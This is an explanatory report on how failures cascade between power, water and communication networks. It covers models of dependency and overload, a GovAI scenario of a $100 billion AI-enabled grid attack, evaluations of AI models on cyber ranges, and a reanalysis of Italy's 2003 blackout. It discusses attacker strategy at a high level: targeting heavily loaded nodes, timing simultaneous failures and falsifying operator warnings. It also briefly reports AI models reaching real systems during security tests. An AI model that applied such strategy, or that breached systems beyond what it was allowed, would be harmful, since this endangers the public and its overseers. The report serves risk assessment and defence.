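# Which interdependent infrastructure networks would fail in cascade under AI-enabled attack

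## How failures spread between infrastructure networks

Electricity, gas, water, telecommunications and computing networks depend on one another. Water utilities need electricity for their pumps, gas-fired power stations need gas, and grid control rooms need data lines to monitor the grid. A failure in one network can therefore disable parts of another. Engineers call a sequence of failures a cascade when each one helps cause the next. Dobson, in *Analysis of Cascading Infrastructure Failures*, treats cascading as the main way a limited attack or accident grows into a widespread failure, because each loss weakens the system and makes further losses more likely.

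Grid regulators define "cascading" more narrowly. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which writes reliability standards for the grids of the United States and Canada, uses the term only for an uncontrolled series of losses that spreads beyond an area that studies had marked out in advance (ps-wiki's *Cascading* reproduces the wording).

In an AI-enabled attack, AI systems carry out, or substantially help with, the planning, intrusion or coordination. Such an attack affects the same pumps, breakers and control rooms as a storm, so how the damage spreads depends on the network as well as the attacker.

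A network consists of nodes and links. In a power grid, the nodes are power stations and substations, and the links are the lines between them. One component depends on another, often in a different network, when it needs a service from the other to work. Dependencies have a direction. A railway signal depends on the grid, for example, but the grid works without the signal. Networks are interdependent when they depend on each other. Petit and Lewis (2015), of Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, draw this distinction in the same terms. A failure can spread out of a network and return to it only if the dependencies form a loop.

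### Four kinds of dependency

Rinaldi, Peerenboom and Kelly set out the usual classification in *Identifying, Understanding, and Analyzing Critical Infrastructure Interdependencies* (2001). They had recent disruptions in mind, such as the 1998 failure of the Galaxy 4 telecommunications satellite and California's long power crisis.

A physical dependency exists where one infrastructure needs the material output of another. Rinaldi and colleagues give the example of a railway and a coal-fired power station, each of which supplies something the other needs. A cyber dependency exists where an infrastructure needs information that arrives over a data network. Power grids have depended in this way on SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) systems since operators computerised grid control. SCADA is a type of operational technology, the computers and controllers that run physical equipment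 such as pumps, valves and breakers.

A geographic dependency comes from proximity alone. If a power line and a fibre-optic cable hang under the same bridge, damage to the bridge can cut both, although neither needs the other. The last kind, logical dependency, covers every other way one network can affect another, usually through human decisions. For example, cheap petrol can lead more holidaymakers to drive, which congests the roads.

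Two facilities can be linked by several of the four kinds of dependency at once. Analysts can find pipes, cables and shared bridges on maps, but not logical dependencies. In *Incorporating Logical Dependencies and Interdependencies into Infrastructure Analyses*, Petit and Lewis (2016) criticize assessments for rarely including logical dependencies and tending to classify them as "human factors". A ranking of weak points based on maps will miss failures that spread through prices, contracts or an operator's precautionary shutdown.

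### Loss of support or connection

Predicting when a component will fail requires a rule for how failures spread, as well as knowledge of which components it depends on. Researchers have proposed several such rules, which *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (Valdez, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2020) groups by mechanism.

The simplest rule is that a node fails when it loses something it needs. It may lose a supplier in another network, as when a telephone exchange loses its electricity. It can also fail with its suppliers intact if it loses its connection to the rest of its own network. Models that test for this connection usually count a node as working only if it belongs to the giant component, the one connected part that contains a large share of all the nodes. The interdependent-network model, which physicists linked to Italy's 2003 blackout, applies both tests in turn.

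Whether a giant component exists depends on how the links are arranged. Gross and Barth (2022), in *Network Robustness Revisited*, give a convenient test for networks with randomly placed links. Follow a link to its end and count the further links there. Call the average count *q*. If *p<sub>k</sub>* is the share of nodes that have *k* links, and *z* is the average number of links per node, then

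$$q=\frac{1}{z}\sum_k k(k-1)\,p_k$$

and a giant component exists when *q* is greater than 1, since a traveller who finds more than one new link at every stop can keep going. If each node survives with probability *p*, the average falls to *pq*, so the critical fraction of nodes that must survive is *p<sub>c</sub>* = 1/*q*. In a random network where every node has three links, *q* is 2, and the giant component disappears once half the nodes have gone.

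Real infrastructure does not have randomly placed links, and Gross and Barth point out that one can construct a network with *q* = 100 and no giant component, or with *q* = 0.01 and a giant component. Zhuang, Arenas and Yağan (2017) raise a more basic objection in *Cascading failures in interdependent systems under a flow redistribution model*. They accept the giant-component rule for communication networks, where connectivity is most of what matters, but reject it for power and transport, where failures usually spread because flows shift to the remaining parts of the network and overload them.

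### Overload

Motter and Lai (2002), in *Cascade-based attacks on complex networks*, wrote the standard overload rule. Each node *j* normally carries a load *L<sub>j</sub>* and has a capacity

$$C_j=(1+\alpha)L_j$$

where the tolerance α is the spare capacity as a share of normal load. When a node fails, its traffic takes other routes. Any node whose new load exceeds its capacity then fails as well, the traffic moves again, and the process repeats until every survivor is within its limit.

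Suppose four parallel lines each have a capacity of 100. When one fails, the remaining lines share its load equally, which is the rule Zhuang and colleagues use.

| Normal load on each line | Load on each survivor after one loss | Load on each survivor after two losses |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 66.7 | 100 |
| 75 | 100 | 150 |
| 76 | 101.3 | 152 |

Consider four lines that share a load equally, each with a capacity of 100. If each carries 75 and one fails, the other three must carry 100 each, exactly their capacity, so they still deliver the full 300. If each carries 76, the three survivors would need to carry 101.3 each, so they all fail and nothing is delivered. For *n* equal lines, the survivors hold after a single loss if α, each line's spare capacity as a fraction of its normal load, is at least 1/(*n* − 1), which is a third for four lines.

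The right-hand column matters more for deliberate attacks. Lines that run at 75 survive any single loss but all fail if two are lost at once. To survive two losses, they would have to run at 50, and the owner would lose a third of the throughput.

Electricity spreads over every available path according to the electrical properties of each, rather than dividing equally. A power-flow model calculates the result, whereas a topological model uses only the pattern of connections. Because power reroutes, the next overload can be far from the first failure, as *Robustness and resilience of complex networks* (2025) notes, and nobody yet has a full mathematical account of where it will appear.

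The assumed timing of failures can also change the blackout sizes that a model predicts for the same grid. According to Valdez and colleagues, models that remove one overloaded line at a time and then recalculate the flows produce blackouts of all sizes, in roughly the proportions recorded on real grids. Models that remove all the overloaded components at once tend to produce either very small or very large blackouts.

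Coupling two networks can also make them more robust. Zhuang and colleagues studied networks in which a failed line passes part of its load to a second network. Some intermediate degree of sharing generally made the pair most robust, because each could use the other's spare capacity. This result applies to networks that can carry each other's load, such as neighbouring power grids, but not to a power grid and a water utility, which cannot carry electricity.

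### Thresholds

*A simple model of global cascades on random networks* (Watts, 2002) starts from fads and collective action, where people act once enough of their neighbours have. The same rule can describe equipment, with a node failing when the failed share of its neighbours reaches a threshold φ. If φ is one quarter, a node with four neighbours fails as soon as one of them does, but a node with five fails only when two do.

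Watts called a node vulnerable if the failure of one neighbour is enough to make it fail, which is the case when it has no more than 1/φ neighbours. A small shock can spread through a large network only if the vulnerable nodes form a connected chain across it. The test for this is the same as the test for a giant component, except that each term in the sum for *q* counts only the vulnerable nodes. If φ is one quarter and every node has three links, all the nodes are vulnerable and one failure can spread through the network, but if every node has five links, none is vulnerable and a single failure does not spread.

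Real networks mix well-connected and poorly connected nodes, and Watts found two regimes in which cascades are dangerous. In sparse networks, cascades come in many sizes, and the best-connected nodes are far more likely than average ones to start a large one. In dense networks, most shocks die out immediately, but a rare one takes down nearly the whole network, and the best-connected nodes are not much more likely than others to trigger it. This makes it harder to rank nodes for protection, because the number of connections a node has is a weaker guide to whether it could start the most damaging cascades.

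### Common causes

Many components that share a flaw, a supplier or a hazard can also fail together without any of them causing another's failure. This is called common-cause failure. Fraunhofer's *Common Cause Failure* gives the example of a hurricane that blocks roads and brings down telephone and power lines within the same few hours. Bad software updates have also caused computers on several continents to fail together.

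The three spreading rules don't apply to common-cause failures, because nothing spreads between the networks. Some analysts also put the shared bridge in this group. Fraunhofer's *Geographical Dependency* cites a model that treats geographic dependency as a common-cause event, not a dependency. That seems to describe the mechanism correctly, though Rinaldi's geographic category is still a useful reminder to check which infrastructure shares a location.

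Cascading failures and common-cause failures require different protection. Backup generators at a telephone exchange interrupt a cascade from the grid, but they do not help with a fault in software that the exchange shares with a thousand others. The remedy for that is a different supplier or a slower roll-out of updates. The two kinds of failure can also combine, when a common cause disables several components at once and the resulting overloads disable more. A coordinated attack works this way, with the attacker as the common cause.

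### Random and targeted removal

Storms and wear disable parts of a network regardless of their importance, but an attacker can target the most important ones. Albert, Jeong and Barabási (2000), in *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks*, measured the effect of such targeting on two model networks with 10,000 nodes and 20,000 links each. In one, most nodes had about the same number of links. The other was scale-free, with very few links for most nodes and a great many for a handful. They removed nodes, either at random or starting with the best connected, and tracked the average length of the shortest path between the remaining nodes.

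In the even network, it made little difference how the removed nodes were chosen. In the scale-free network, removing the best-connected 5% of nodes doubled the average path length, while removing 5% at random left it unchanged, because random removal mostly hits nodes with one or two links, which few paths use. On a map of the Internet with 6,209 nodes, removing the best-connected 2.5% more than tripled the average path length, while removing 2.5% at random had no effect. Removing about 3%, again starting with the best-connected nodes, broke the network into fragments.

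Albert and colleagues studied how networks stay connected when nodes are removed, without modeling the load each node carries. Motter and Lai added overload and found that removing a single well-chosen node could cause widespread failure. In scale-free networks of about 5,000 nodes with a tolerance of 0.2, removing one of the most heavily loaded nodes disabled or disconnected more than 3,000 others, while removing a random node had almost no effect.

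Their test on a map of the western United States grid is more directly relevant to ranking substations for protection. Nodes in that grid have fairly similar numbers of links. Removing one of the best-connected nodes triggered no large cascade, but removing one of the most heavily loaded cut the largest connected part of the grid to less than half its size, even when every node could carry twice its normal load. A defender who ranked substations by their number of connections would therefore have protected the wrong ones.

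Motter and Lai measure a substation's load by counting the shortest paths that pass through it. Electricity does not follow shortest paths, so their results do not establish which substations matter in the real western grid. Valdez and colleagues acknowledge that models of this kind show possible mechanisms and cannot precisely predict how a particular system will behave.

### What stops a cascade

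Grid operators plan for failures using the N-1 rule, which requires a grid to survive the loss of any single major component. European Union law (EUR-Lex) requires the remaining elements to be able to handle the new situation within their security limits. In the four-line example, 75 is the highest load that satisfies the rule.

The same law defines an "ordinary" contingency as the loss of a single element, an "exceptional" one as simultaneous losses with a common cause, and an "out-of-range" one as simultaneous losses without a common cause. A plain N-1 test does not cover an attack on several sites at once, whether the attack is classed as exceptional or out-of-range.

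If the limits fail, operators can still shed load, deliberately cutting off some customers to keep the rest of the grid running. With the four lines at 76, shedding 4 of the 304 units as soon as the first line fails brings the other three back to 100 each. About 1.3% of demand loses power instead of all of it. This works only if operators cut the load before the remaining lines trip, but European rules allow brief overloads that cause no physical damage, so operators can have time to act that the models leave out.

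A grid can also break into islands, which are disconnected parts that must each balance their own generation and demand. An island that does this still has power, although a giant-component model would treat it as failed.

*Overload-Based Cascades in Multiplex Flow Networks with Partial Functionality* (İrsoy and Yağan, 2026) models nodes that carry two services and can lose one while keeping the other. These networks withstood larger attacks than networks in which a failing node lost both.

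Backup supply is the main protection against failures spreading between networks. A mobile-phone mast with four hours of battery power keeps working through a three-hour blackout but is down for the last six hours of a ten-hour one. A map of dependencies that omits durations cannot distinguish these cases. How far a failure spreads therefore depends as much on restoration time as on the initial damage. Motter and Lai's model does not include restoration time, because its failed nodes never return to service.

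AI assistance could change how well an attacker identifies the heavily loaded nodes, how many sites fail in the same hour, and how long operators need to regain control. Judging a real incident requires knowing which networks depended on which, how long the backups lasted, how many sites would have to fail together before the rest could not cope, and how long repair would take.

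## The $100 billion grid attack scenario and what AI adds to it

A cyberattack on the United States grid would have to leave about 100 million people without power for roughly a week to do $100 billion of damage, according to *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* (GovAI, 2026). GovAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI, is a research organisation that studies the risks of advanced AI. It started with the damage figure and worked out what attack would cause it, to judge whether AI developers could use this scenario to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards.

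GovAI puts the disruption at four orders of magnitude above any recorded cyberattack on a grid. A rough calculation gives the same answer. A week without power for 100 million people is 700 million person-days. ASIS International's *PM Confirms Poland Stopped Major Cyberattack Targeting its Energy Grid* reports that the December 2015 attack on Ukraine's grid affected 250,000 people. Power returned within about six hours, so that outage came to about 62,500 person-days. The scenario is about 11,000 times as large, with 400 times as many people losing power for 28 times as long.

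The same figures imply an average cost of about $143 per person per day. The first hours of a blackout would cost relatively little and later days would cost more as backup supplies run out, but the average is useful for comparing scenarios.

### An insurer's version of the same attack

The insurance market Lloyd's of London and the University of Cambridge's Centre for Risk Studies published a similar scenario, *Business Blackout*, in 2015. In it, hackers cut power to 93 million people in 15 states and Washington, D.C. Insurance Journal reports that insurance claims could exceed $70 billion. SecurityBrief UK reports a total economic loss of about $243 billion, or more than $1 trillion in an extreme variant.

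| | GovAI | Lloyd's and Cambridge |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | A level of damage | A successful attack |
| People without power | About 100 million | 93 million |
| Economic loss | $100 billion | $243 billion, or over $1 trillion |
| Loss per person | $1,000 | About $2,600, or over $10,700 |
| What the attacker must do | Coordinate attacks on dozens to hundreds of targets | Disable 10% of the generators targeted |

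The two scenarios affect almost the same number of people, so the difference in losses must come from the length of the outage and its daily cost. At $143 per person per day, a loss of $243 billion would require an average outage of 18 days.

Lloyd's and Cambridge wanted to estimate what a successful attack would cost insurers, so they assumed it would succeed. Their scenario also gives the attackers a wide margin for error. The Council on Foreign Relations points out that the blackout would spread even if nine out of ten targeted generators stayed online. The scenario is good evidence about the consequences of a very large attack, but it provides almost none about whether anyone could carry one out, which GovAI examined.

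### Why coordination is the limit

GovAI considered attacks that damage important equipment and attacks that start a cascading blackout and then prolong it. It found no single technical bottleneck in either. Attackers appear to be limited by their capacity to run an operation that combines many different skills against dozens to hundreds of targets.

The attacker needs so many targets because the N-1 rule, load shedding and islanding let a grid absorb isolated losses. If the attacker disabled one site a week, operators would have time to repair each before the next failed. A blackout on this scale requires many losses within a short time and damage that crews cannot repair quickly.

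Making many sites fail at once is hard. Suppose an attacker needs 50 sites to fail in the same hour, and each attempt independently has a 90% chance of working. If the attacker prepares 50 sites, the chance that all fail is about 0.5%. Preparing 60 raises the chance that at least 50 fail to about 97%. With a 10% success rate, as in the Lloyd's scenario, the attacker would need to prepare around 600 sites.

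Spare attempts make up for unreliable ones, but they also make the operation easier to detect. If each attempt carries a 1% risk that a defender notices and warns everyone else, an operation against 60 sites has about a 55% chance of staying secret, and one against 600 has about a 0.2% chance. These numbers are invented, and they treat sites as independent, when many real sites share software, so a flaw in one may open the others. Still, the trade-off matters a great deal for AI-enabled attacks, because AI makes it easier to add attempts without necessarily making each one harder to detect.

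### What AI systems have done in tests

The best public measurements of how well AI can attack computer networks come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. It builds simulated networks, called cyber ranges, that a model tries to break into without human help. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a range called The Last Ones, which simulates a small, weakly defended company. It succeeded in three of ten attempts at a task that would take people around 20 hours, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*.

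A later version of the same model succeeded in six out of ten attempts. Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that it also completed Cooling Tower, which no earlier model had done, in three out of ten attempts. Cooling Tower includes an industrial control system and is the closest of these ranges to what a utility runs.

AISI then spent five months building a much harder range, Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber defence agency, helped review the design, and the builders did not deliberately plant a way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

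*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

These results are remarkable, but *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists several features of the test that made it easier than a real attack. AISI switched off the models' safeguards. Automated protection ran on the machines, but no person or AI system was watching for intruders or responding to them. A setup error gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended. The network was small, had no real users and lacked software patches issued since September. AISI also points out that better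 tools, a bigger budget or a human guide could have improved the models' performance, so the results are not an upper limit.

A further problem for the grid scenario is that every run attacked the same network. Twelve successes in twelve runs imply, with 95% confidence, a success rate of at least 78% on that network. They are much weaker evidence about fifty different networks, each with its own equipment and history. Zero Energy also contained no power equipment.

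*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a separate evaluation by the security company Irregular, reports that the model scored 100% on simulated network attacks and 100% on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, up from 94% and 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The model barely improved at evading detection, the skill that a long, secret campaign against many sites would need most, scoring 52% compared with 51% for the older model.

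Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. This seems to conflict with the Zero Energy result, since AISI calls that network hardened too. The most likely explanation is that the two organisations use "hardened" differently, and that the lack of defenders and the extra starting access helped the models in AISI's test.

The security company Frenos tested ten AI models on attacks against industrial systems, giving them information about potential targets and asking them to work out the steps towards a set objective. Sabin (2026) reports in *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems* that Frenos ran nearly 17,000 tests, including 2,520 attempts to construct a complete attack plan. Three models succeeded about 90% of the time. Three others that Frenos counted as frontier models succeeded only 17.9% to 31.9% of the time, less than the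 best foreign open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, at 36.2%. The best American open-weight model succeeded 5.2% of the time.

Frenos scored the plans but did not execute any of them. A plan that looks complete on paper can still fail because a diagram is out of date or a valve sticks. The models also did not have to gather the information about the targets. Frenos has not named the models, so outsiders cannot repeat the test or learn why the frontier models did so badly. However, the researchers used a simple setup, and they think a better one would have raised the scores. The result makes it harder to argue that AI systems lack the knowledge to plan an industrial attack, but it does not show how likely an attack is to work.

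### Could teams of AI agents do the coordinating?

The limit GovAI identifies is organisational, and AI agents may be good at organising large amounts of skilled work. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on export controls for advanced AI, argues more generally that skilled labour has been the main constraint on the number of attacks and that AI is removing it. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) describes autonomous agents that already conduct multi-stage attacks at a speed and scale human teams cannot match.

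The Zero Energy costs support this. At $168 a run, 60 attempts would cost about $10,000 and 600 about $100,000. With enough computing power, they could all run in parallel in less than a day. A government that once needed hundreds of trained operators for the intrusion work might need only a few people to supervise it. Agents can also build on one another's progress. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* reports that one model saved time and money by continuing from where a different model had broken in.

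Attackers are starting to work this way. In November 2026 the NCSC reported a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The agency said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent, but exploited only weaknesses that were already known. In January 2026 an intruder at a water utility used Anthropic's Claude for much of the technical work. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* found that the intruder's techniques were well documented but their speed was unusual.

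All of this is evidence that AI increases the number of attacks. A thousand separate break-ins on different days would be expensive, but the grid would survive them for the same reason it survives storms. The $100 billion scenario requires the break-ins to stay hidden until all of them are ready, and then to take effect together. No public test has measured whether AI can do this. AISI's ranges have typically had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off an alert, so a model could set off many alerts and still get full marks.

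The evidence therefore supports about half of the claim that agents remove the coordination limit. Agents have made the labour cheap, but it is unknown whether they can run dozens of intrusions undetected for weeks against people who are looking for them, and Irregular's evasion scores are a reason for doubt. Those scores could rise quickly, as the others did, so it would be a mistake to base a defence plan on their staying at 52%.

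### Obstacles outside the network

An attacker who gets into a utility's computers may not know how to break the equipment those computers control. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) draws on Kaspersky's review of about forty attacks on industrial organisations in the second quarter of 2026. Most were ordinary phishing and ransomware. In the few that reached machinery, the results depended on whether the attacker understood the equipment. One intruder who did destroyed the refrigeration compressors at a food producer, and engineers needed most of a week to rebuild the system because the replacements did not match the originals.

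Each site differs in this way, so the engineering is harder to scale than the intrusion. An agent can reuse a method for stealing passwords at many companies, but it has to work out each plant's physical limits separately, often from documents kept only on site. The Frenos result suggests that models can do much of this reasoning once they have the documents. Collecting accurate documents for dozens of sites may take longer than the reasoning itself.

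Operators can also restore power by hand, as Ukrainian crews did in 2015 by going to substations and operating the switches themselves. If an attack opened the switches at 200 sites without damaging anything, and 20 crews each needed four hours per site, including travel, they would finish in 40 hours. To keep the power off for longer, the attacker would have to break equipment or keep disrupting the restoration, and either is much harder than the first intrusion.

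This protection is weaker than it sounds, because utilities would need enough trained people, spare parts and working telephones in many places at once. The President's National Infrastructure Advisory Council concluded that existing plans, resources and coordination "would be outmatched" by a catastrophic outage, according to Microgrid Knowledge. CSIS's *How the U.S. Can Survive a Large-Scale AI Cyberattack* adds that federal agencies have coordinated poorly even in smaller cyberattacks. The need to coordinate limits defenders as well as attackers, and AI has not yet made coordination much easier for defenders.

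GovAI thinks the most capable states may already be able to mount a $100 billion attack, and that fear of retaliation or escalation deters them outside active conflict. If so, better AI would have an unclear effect on the risk from those states, because they already have the ability to attack. NCSC similarly judges in *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) that AI will probably make hostile actors faster and more efficient without changing what they want.

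That is some comfort in peacetime but very little in a war, when a defence ministry most needs the grid. Deterrence also requires the victim to know who attacked, and RAND warns that AI agents could make this harder when they take over systems that somebody else had already broken into. Nor would a threat of retaliation deter an agent that acts without anyone's orders. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests in the summer of 2026, mostly by basic means. None of these incidents was remotely on the scale of a blackout, but deterrence was not designed for cases like these.

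### Why $10 billion may be the better threshold

AI developers and governments use thresholds to decide when a model needs costly protections. GovAI concludes that the $100 billion grid attack would make a poor threshold. An AI system that let low-skilled attackers carry it out would probably have created worse dangers in other fields already, so the threshold would be reached too late to be useful. Top-tier states may already be able to carry out the attack, so a model crossing the threshold would make little clear difference to the risk from them.

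GovAI finds $10 billion attacks "qualitatively easier" than $100 billion ones and thinks they may provide more useful thresholds. At $143 per person per day, $10 billion corresponds to 10 million people without power for a week, or 35 million for two days. That is still about 1,000 times the disruption in Ukraine in 2015. But the attack could stay within one region, and fewer sites would have to fail together, which is the requirement that makes the $100 billion attack so difficult. More actors could plausibly attempt the smaller attack, so AI help would matter more.

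*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) works with a lower figure again, a statutory benchmark of $1 billion. It estimates the harm that AI adds through a given type of attack as

$$\text{added harm}=q\,N_0\,P_{AI}\,H$$

where *N<sub>0</sub>* is the normal number of attempts, *q* is the extra attempts that AI makes possible as a share of that number, *P<sub>AI</sub>* is the chance that one of the extra attempts succeeds, and *H* is the harm from a success. Suppose AI adds one attempt a year. If a $100 billion attack has a 0.01% chance of success and a $10 billion attack has a 1% chance, the expected harm is $10 million a year from the first and $100 million from the second. The smaller attack deserves more attention, although its headline figure is a tenth of the size. These probabilities are only an illustration, and nobody has good estimates of the real ones.

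The formula treats the extra attempts as a fraction of the existing ones, which its source acknowledges is a weakness. With capable agents, the number of attacks may depend on the AI and hardly at all on the number of attackers. In that case, *q* could grow very large, and past attack rates would be a poor guide to future ones.

OpenAI defines its highest cyber threshold, "Critical", by ability rather than estimated damage. OpenAI says a model reaches it if, for example, it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. AISI considers the Zero Energy results consistent with that rating for both Astra models. An ability threshold is easier to test than a damage threshold, but it leaves out everything that happens after the break-in. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* criticises industry thresholds for lacking specific threat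 models, and a grid planner has good reason to agree, because a "Critical" rating does not show how many substations could fail at once.

### The same AI in defenders' hands

Defenders can use the same models to find weaknesses first. AISI spent two weeks using frontier models to search a test copy of its own research platform. It found and fixed several real problems, including one that would have let an attacker impersonate other users. The US Energy Department uses AI to look for vulnerabilities in the grid and to model how critical systems depend on one another, according to Federal News Network's *Energy Department leans on AI to harden the grid, military installations* (2026). Modeling those dependencies could help most against a coordinated attack, because it might show which combinations of failures an N-1 test misses.

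Software makers are already repairing flaws at a record rate. The NCSC's chief executive noted that the Linux kernel project, which maintains the core of a widely used operating system, fixed more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a single month (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

A repair protects a utility only after the utility installs it, and attackers have the advantage at this stage. An attacker's agent can fail and try again, but a defender's agent that makes a mistake in a control room may cause the outage it was meant to prevent. Sabin reports that unexpected traffic can upset industrial equipment, that testing and upgrades can interrupt service, and that many operators are short of staff and money. Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, has warned that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can, and he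 expects AI-enabled attacks to grow as a result.

How long utilities have to catch up depends partly on when open-weight models reach the level of GPT-6.2 Astra, because developers cannot withdraw a model that people have already downloaded. AISI found in 2026 that leading open-weight models matched the cyber ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in mid-November, so at that rate open-weight models would match it between March and June 2027. AISI cautions that this lag may not hold for the latest jumps in ability. Even if the lag doubled, many utilities would struggle to replace old control equipment in that time.

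## Power grids and their control networks: Italy in 2003

On 28 September 2003 all of Italy except Sardinia lost power. Physicists who study networks often cite this blackout as a cascade that passed back and forth between a power grid and the communication network that controls it, but the official investigation describes a different sequence of events. If the physicists are right, an attacker could bring down a grid through its data links alone, and defenders would have to protect the two networks as one system.

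### How the grid failed

The fullest account is the *Final Report of the Investigation Committee on the 28 September 2003 Blackout* (2004) by UCTE, the association of continental Europe's grid operators. At 3 a.m. Italy was importing 6,951 megawatts (MW), a quarter of its load. Pumped-storage plants, which use cheap electricity at night to pump water uphill, were using about 3,500 MW of that load.

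At 03:01 a 380-kilovolt line in Switzerland, carrying about 86% of its maximum, sagged towards a tree. Current jumped to the tree, and the line disconnected. Operators tried to reconnect it, but a protective device blocked them because the voltages at the two ends were too far out of step. The power took other routes, and the load on a second Swiss line rose to about 110% of its rated capacity. The operators did not know that this line could carry the extra current for only about 15 minutes before the hot metal sagged too far.

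Under their checklist, the Swiss coordinators were supposed to ask Italy to switch off its pumps, which Italian operators could do in about five minutes. Instead, they phoned Rome at 03:11 and asked for a 300 MW cut in imports, which took effect at 03:21. At 03:25 current from the second line also jumped to a tree. The remaining lines into Italy overloaded, and within about 12 seconds Italy was cut off from the rest of the European grid.

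The Swiss controllers say they reported the lost line and the overload in the phone call, while the Italian controllers say they heard only a request to import less. Neither side gave investigators a recording. Switzerland's energy office, SFOE, blamed the Italian operator for reacting too slowly and argued that UCTE's interim findings identified only the trigger of the blackout. The Italian and French energy regulators, AEEG and CRE (2004), held their own inquiry and complained that the Swiss office had given them no information. A faster Italian response might have helped, but the Swiss called only about five minutes before the second line reached its limit, and they asked for less than a tenth of the reduction the pumps could have provided.

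Italy's grid could still have kept running after it was cut off from its neighbours. Automatic systems disconnected pumps and customers within seconds and, according to UCTE's figures, came close to restoring the balance between supply and demand.

| Change after Italy's separation | Effect on the power balance (MW) |
|---|---|
| Lost imports | −6,646 |
| Generators that disconnected | −7,532 |
| Pumps and customers cut off automatically | about +10,900 |
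| Response of the remaining generators and load | about +1,400 |
| Shortfall | about −1,900 |

The load shedding more than covered the lost imports, but the island still failed because so many generators also disconnected, for reasons that included low voltage, overheating and overly cautious protective settings. Two and a half minutes after the separation, the grid's frequency had fallen from its normal 50 hertz to 47.5, the level at which the remaining power stations disconnect to avoid damage. *The Italian 2003 blackout* (Berizzi, 2004) also concludes that the automatic load shedding could not restore the balance.

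On these figures, the shed load would have been enough if a quarter less generation had disconnected. This calculation ignores the unstable voltages, but it suggests that hardening money would be well spent on helping generators stay connected through a disturbance. In May 1993, most of Italy separated from the European grid with a deficit of 4,100 MW, and load shedding held the frequency at about 48.8 hertz. UCTE attributes the different outcome in 2003 mainly to the voltage collapse and loss of synchronism that accompanied that separation.

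An inadequate phone call and power line faults at two trees led to the blackout. Half the load was back after six and a half hours and 99% after 15 hours. According to a Hong Kong government summary, the blackout affected about 57 million people, which implies roughly 17 million person-days without power. That is about a fortieth of the disruption in GovAI's $100 billion scenario.

### When the communication network failed

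*Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2010) made the link between power grids and communication networks famous. According to the paper, the shutdown of power stations caused nodes in the Internet communication network to fail, which in turn shut down more power stations.

The loss of control-centre data came too late to have caused the collapse. The grid went down at 03:28. The first data loss in UCTE's account began at 06:31, when a telecommunications company's network became unavailable and Rome stopped receiving data from the Florence area and the north of the Rome area. From 08:50 Rome also lost data from Naples and Palermo. UCTE does not explain why the telecommunications network failed. The three-hour delay would be consistent with backup batteries running out, in which case the blackout caused the communication failure.

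UCTE lists four root causes: failure to reconnect the first line, inadequate response to the overload, unstable voltages, and possibly poor tree cutting. None of these is a failure of the communication network.

Communication failures made restoration harder. Remote switching failed at several sites in the south, so crews travelled to substations and operated equipment on instructions from the control room. UCTE judged that the first data loss had little effect on restoration time but the later losses complicated work in the centre and south. Operators began restoring power to metropolitan Rome at 10:06, while the control centre still had no data from the northern part of the area.

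*Modelling interdependent infrastructures using interacting dynamical models* (Rosato, Issacharoff and colleagues, 2008), which Buldyrev and colleagues cite, makes the more limited claim that communication failures impaired grid control during the restoration. For their simulation, Rosato and colleagues connected a power-flow model of Italy's high-voltage grid, with 310 nodes and 361 lines, to GARR, the Internet backbone for Italian public research. GARR nodes switched off when the power at neighbouring grid nodes fell below a threshold. Grid faults had a magnified effect on Internet service even when the coupling was moderate. The simulation measured only the grid's effects on the Internet, so it provides no evidence that Internet failures shut down power stations.

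The stronger claim has persisted. Havlin, Araújo and colleagues (2010), in a review with the same title as the Buldyrev paper, attributed the blackout to the coupling between the two networks. A decade later, Valdez and colleagues wrote that the failure of communication and transport networks accelerated the failure of the grid.

Information mattered in Italy during the 24 minutes before the second line failed. The data links were working, but the operators did not realise how little time they had. An attacker who delayed or falsified warnings during such a period could do serious damage without disabling any communication node. Disabling two heavily loaded lines at once would leave operators no time to respond. AI assistance would therefore matter most if it improved an attacker's timing, which is the coordination problem that GovAI identified. After the blackout, UCTE called for stability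 studies that cover the loss of two components as well as one.

### How the interdependent-network model works

The mistake about Italy does not make the model's mathematics wrong. The model could still describe some other pair of networks, so its assumptions need a separate test.

Buldyrev and colleagues start with two networks, A and B, that have the same number of nodes. Each node in A depends on one node in B, which depends on it in return. The links within each network are random, and so is the pairing between them. A node works only if

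- its partner in the other network works, and
- it belongs to the giant component of its own network.

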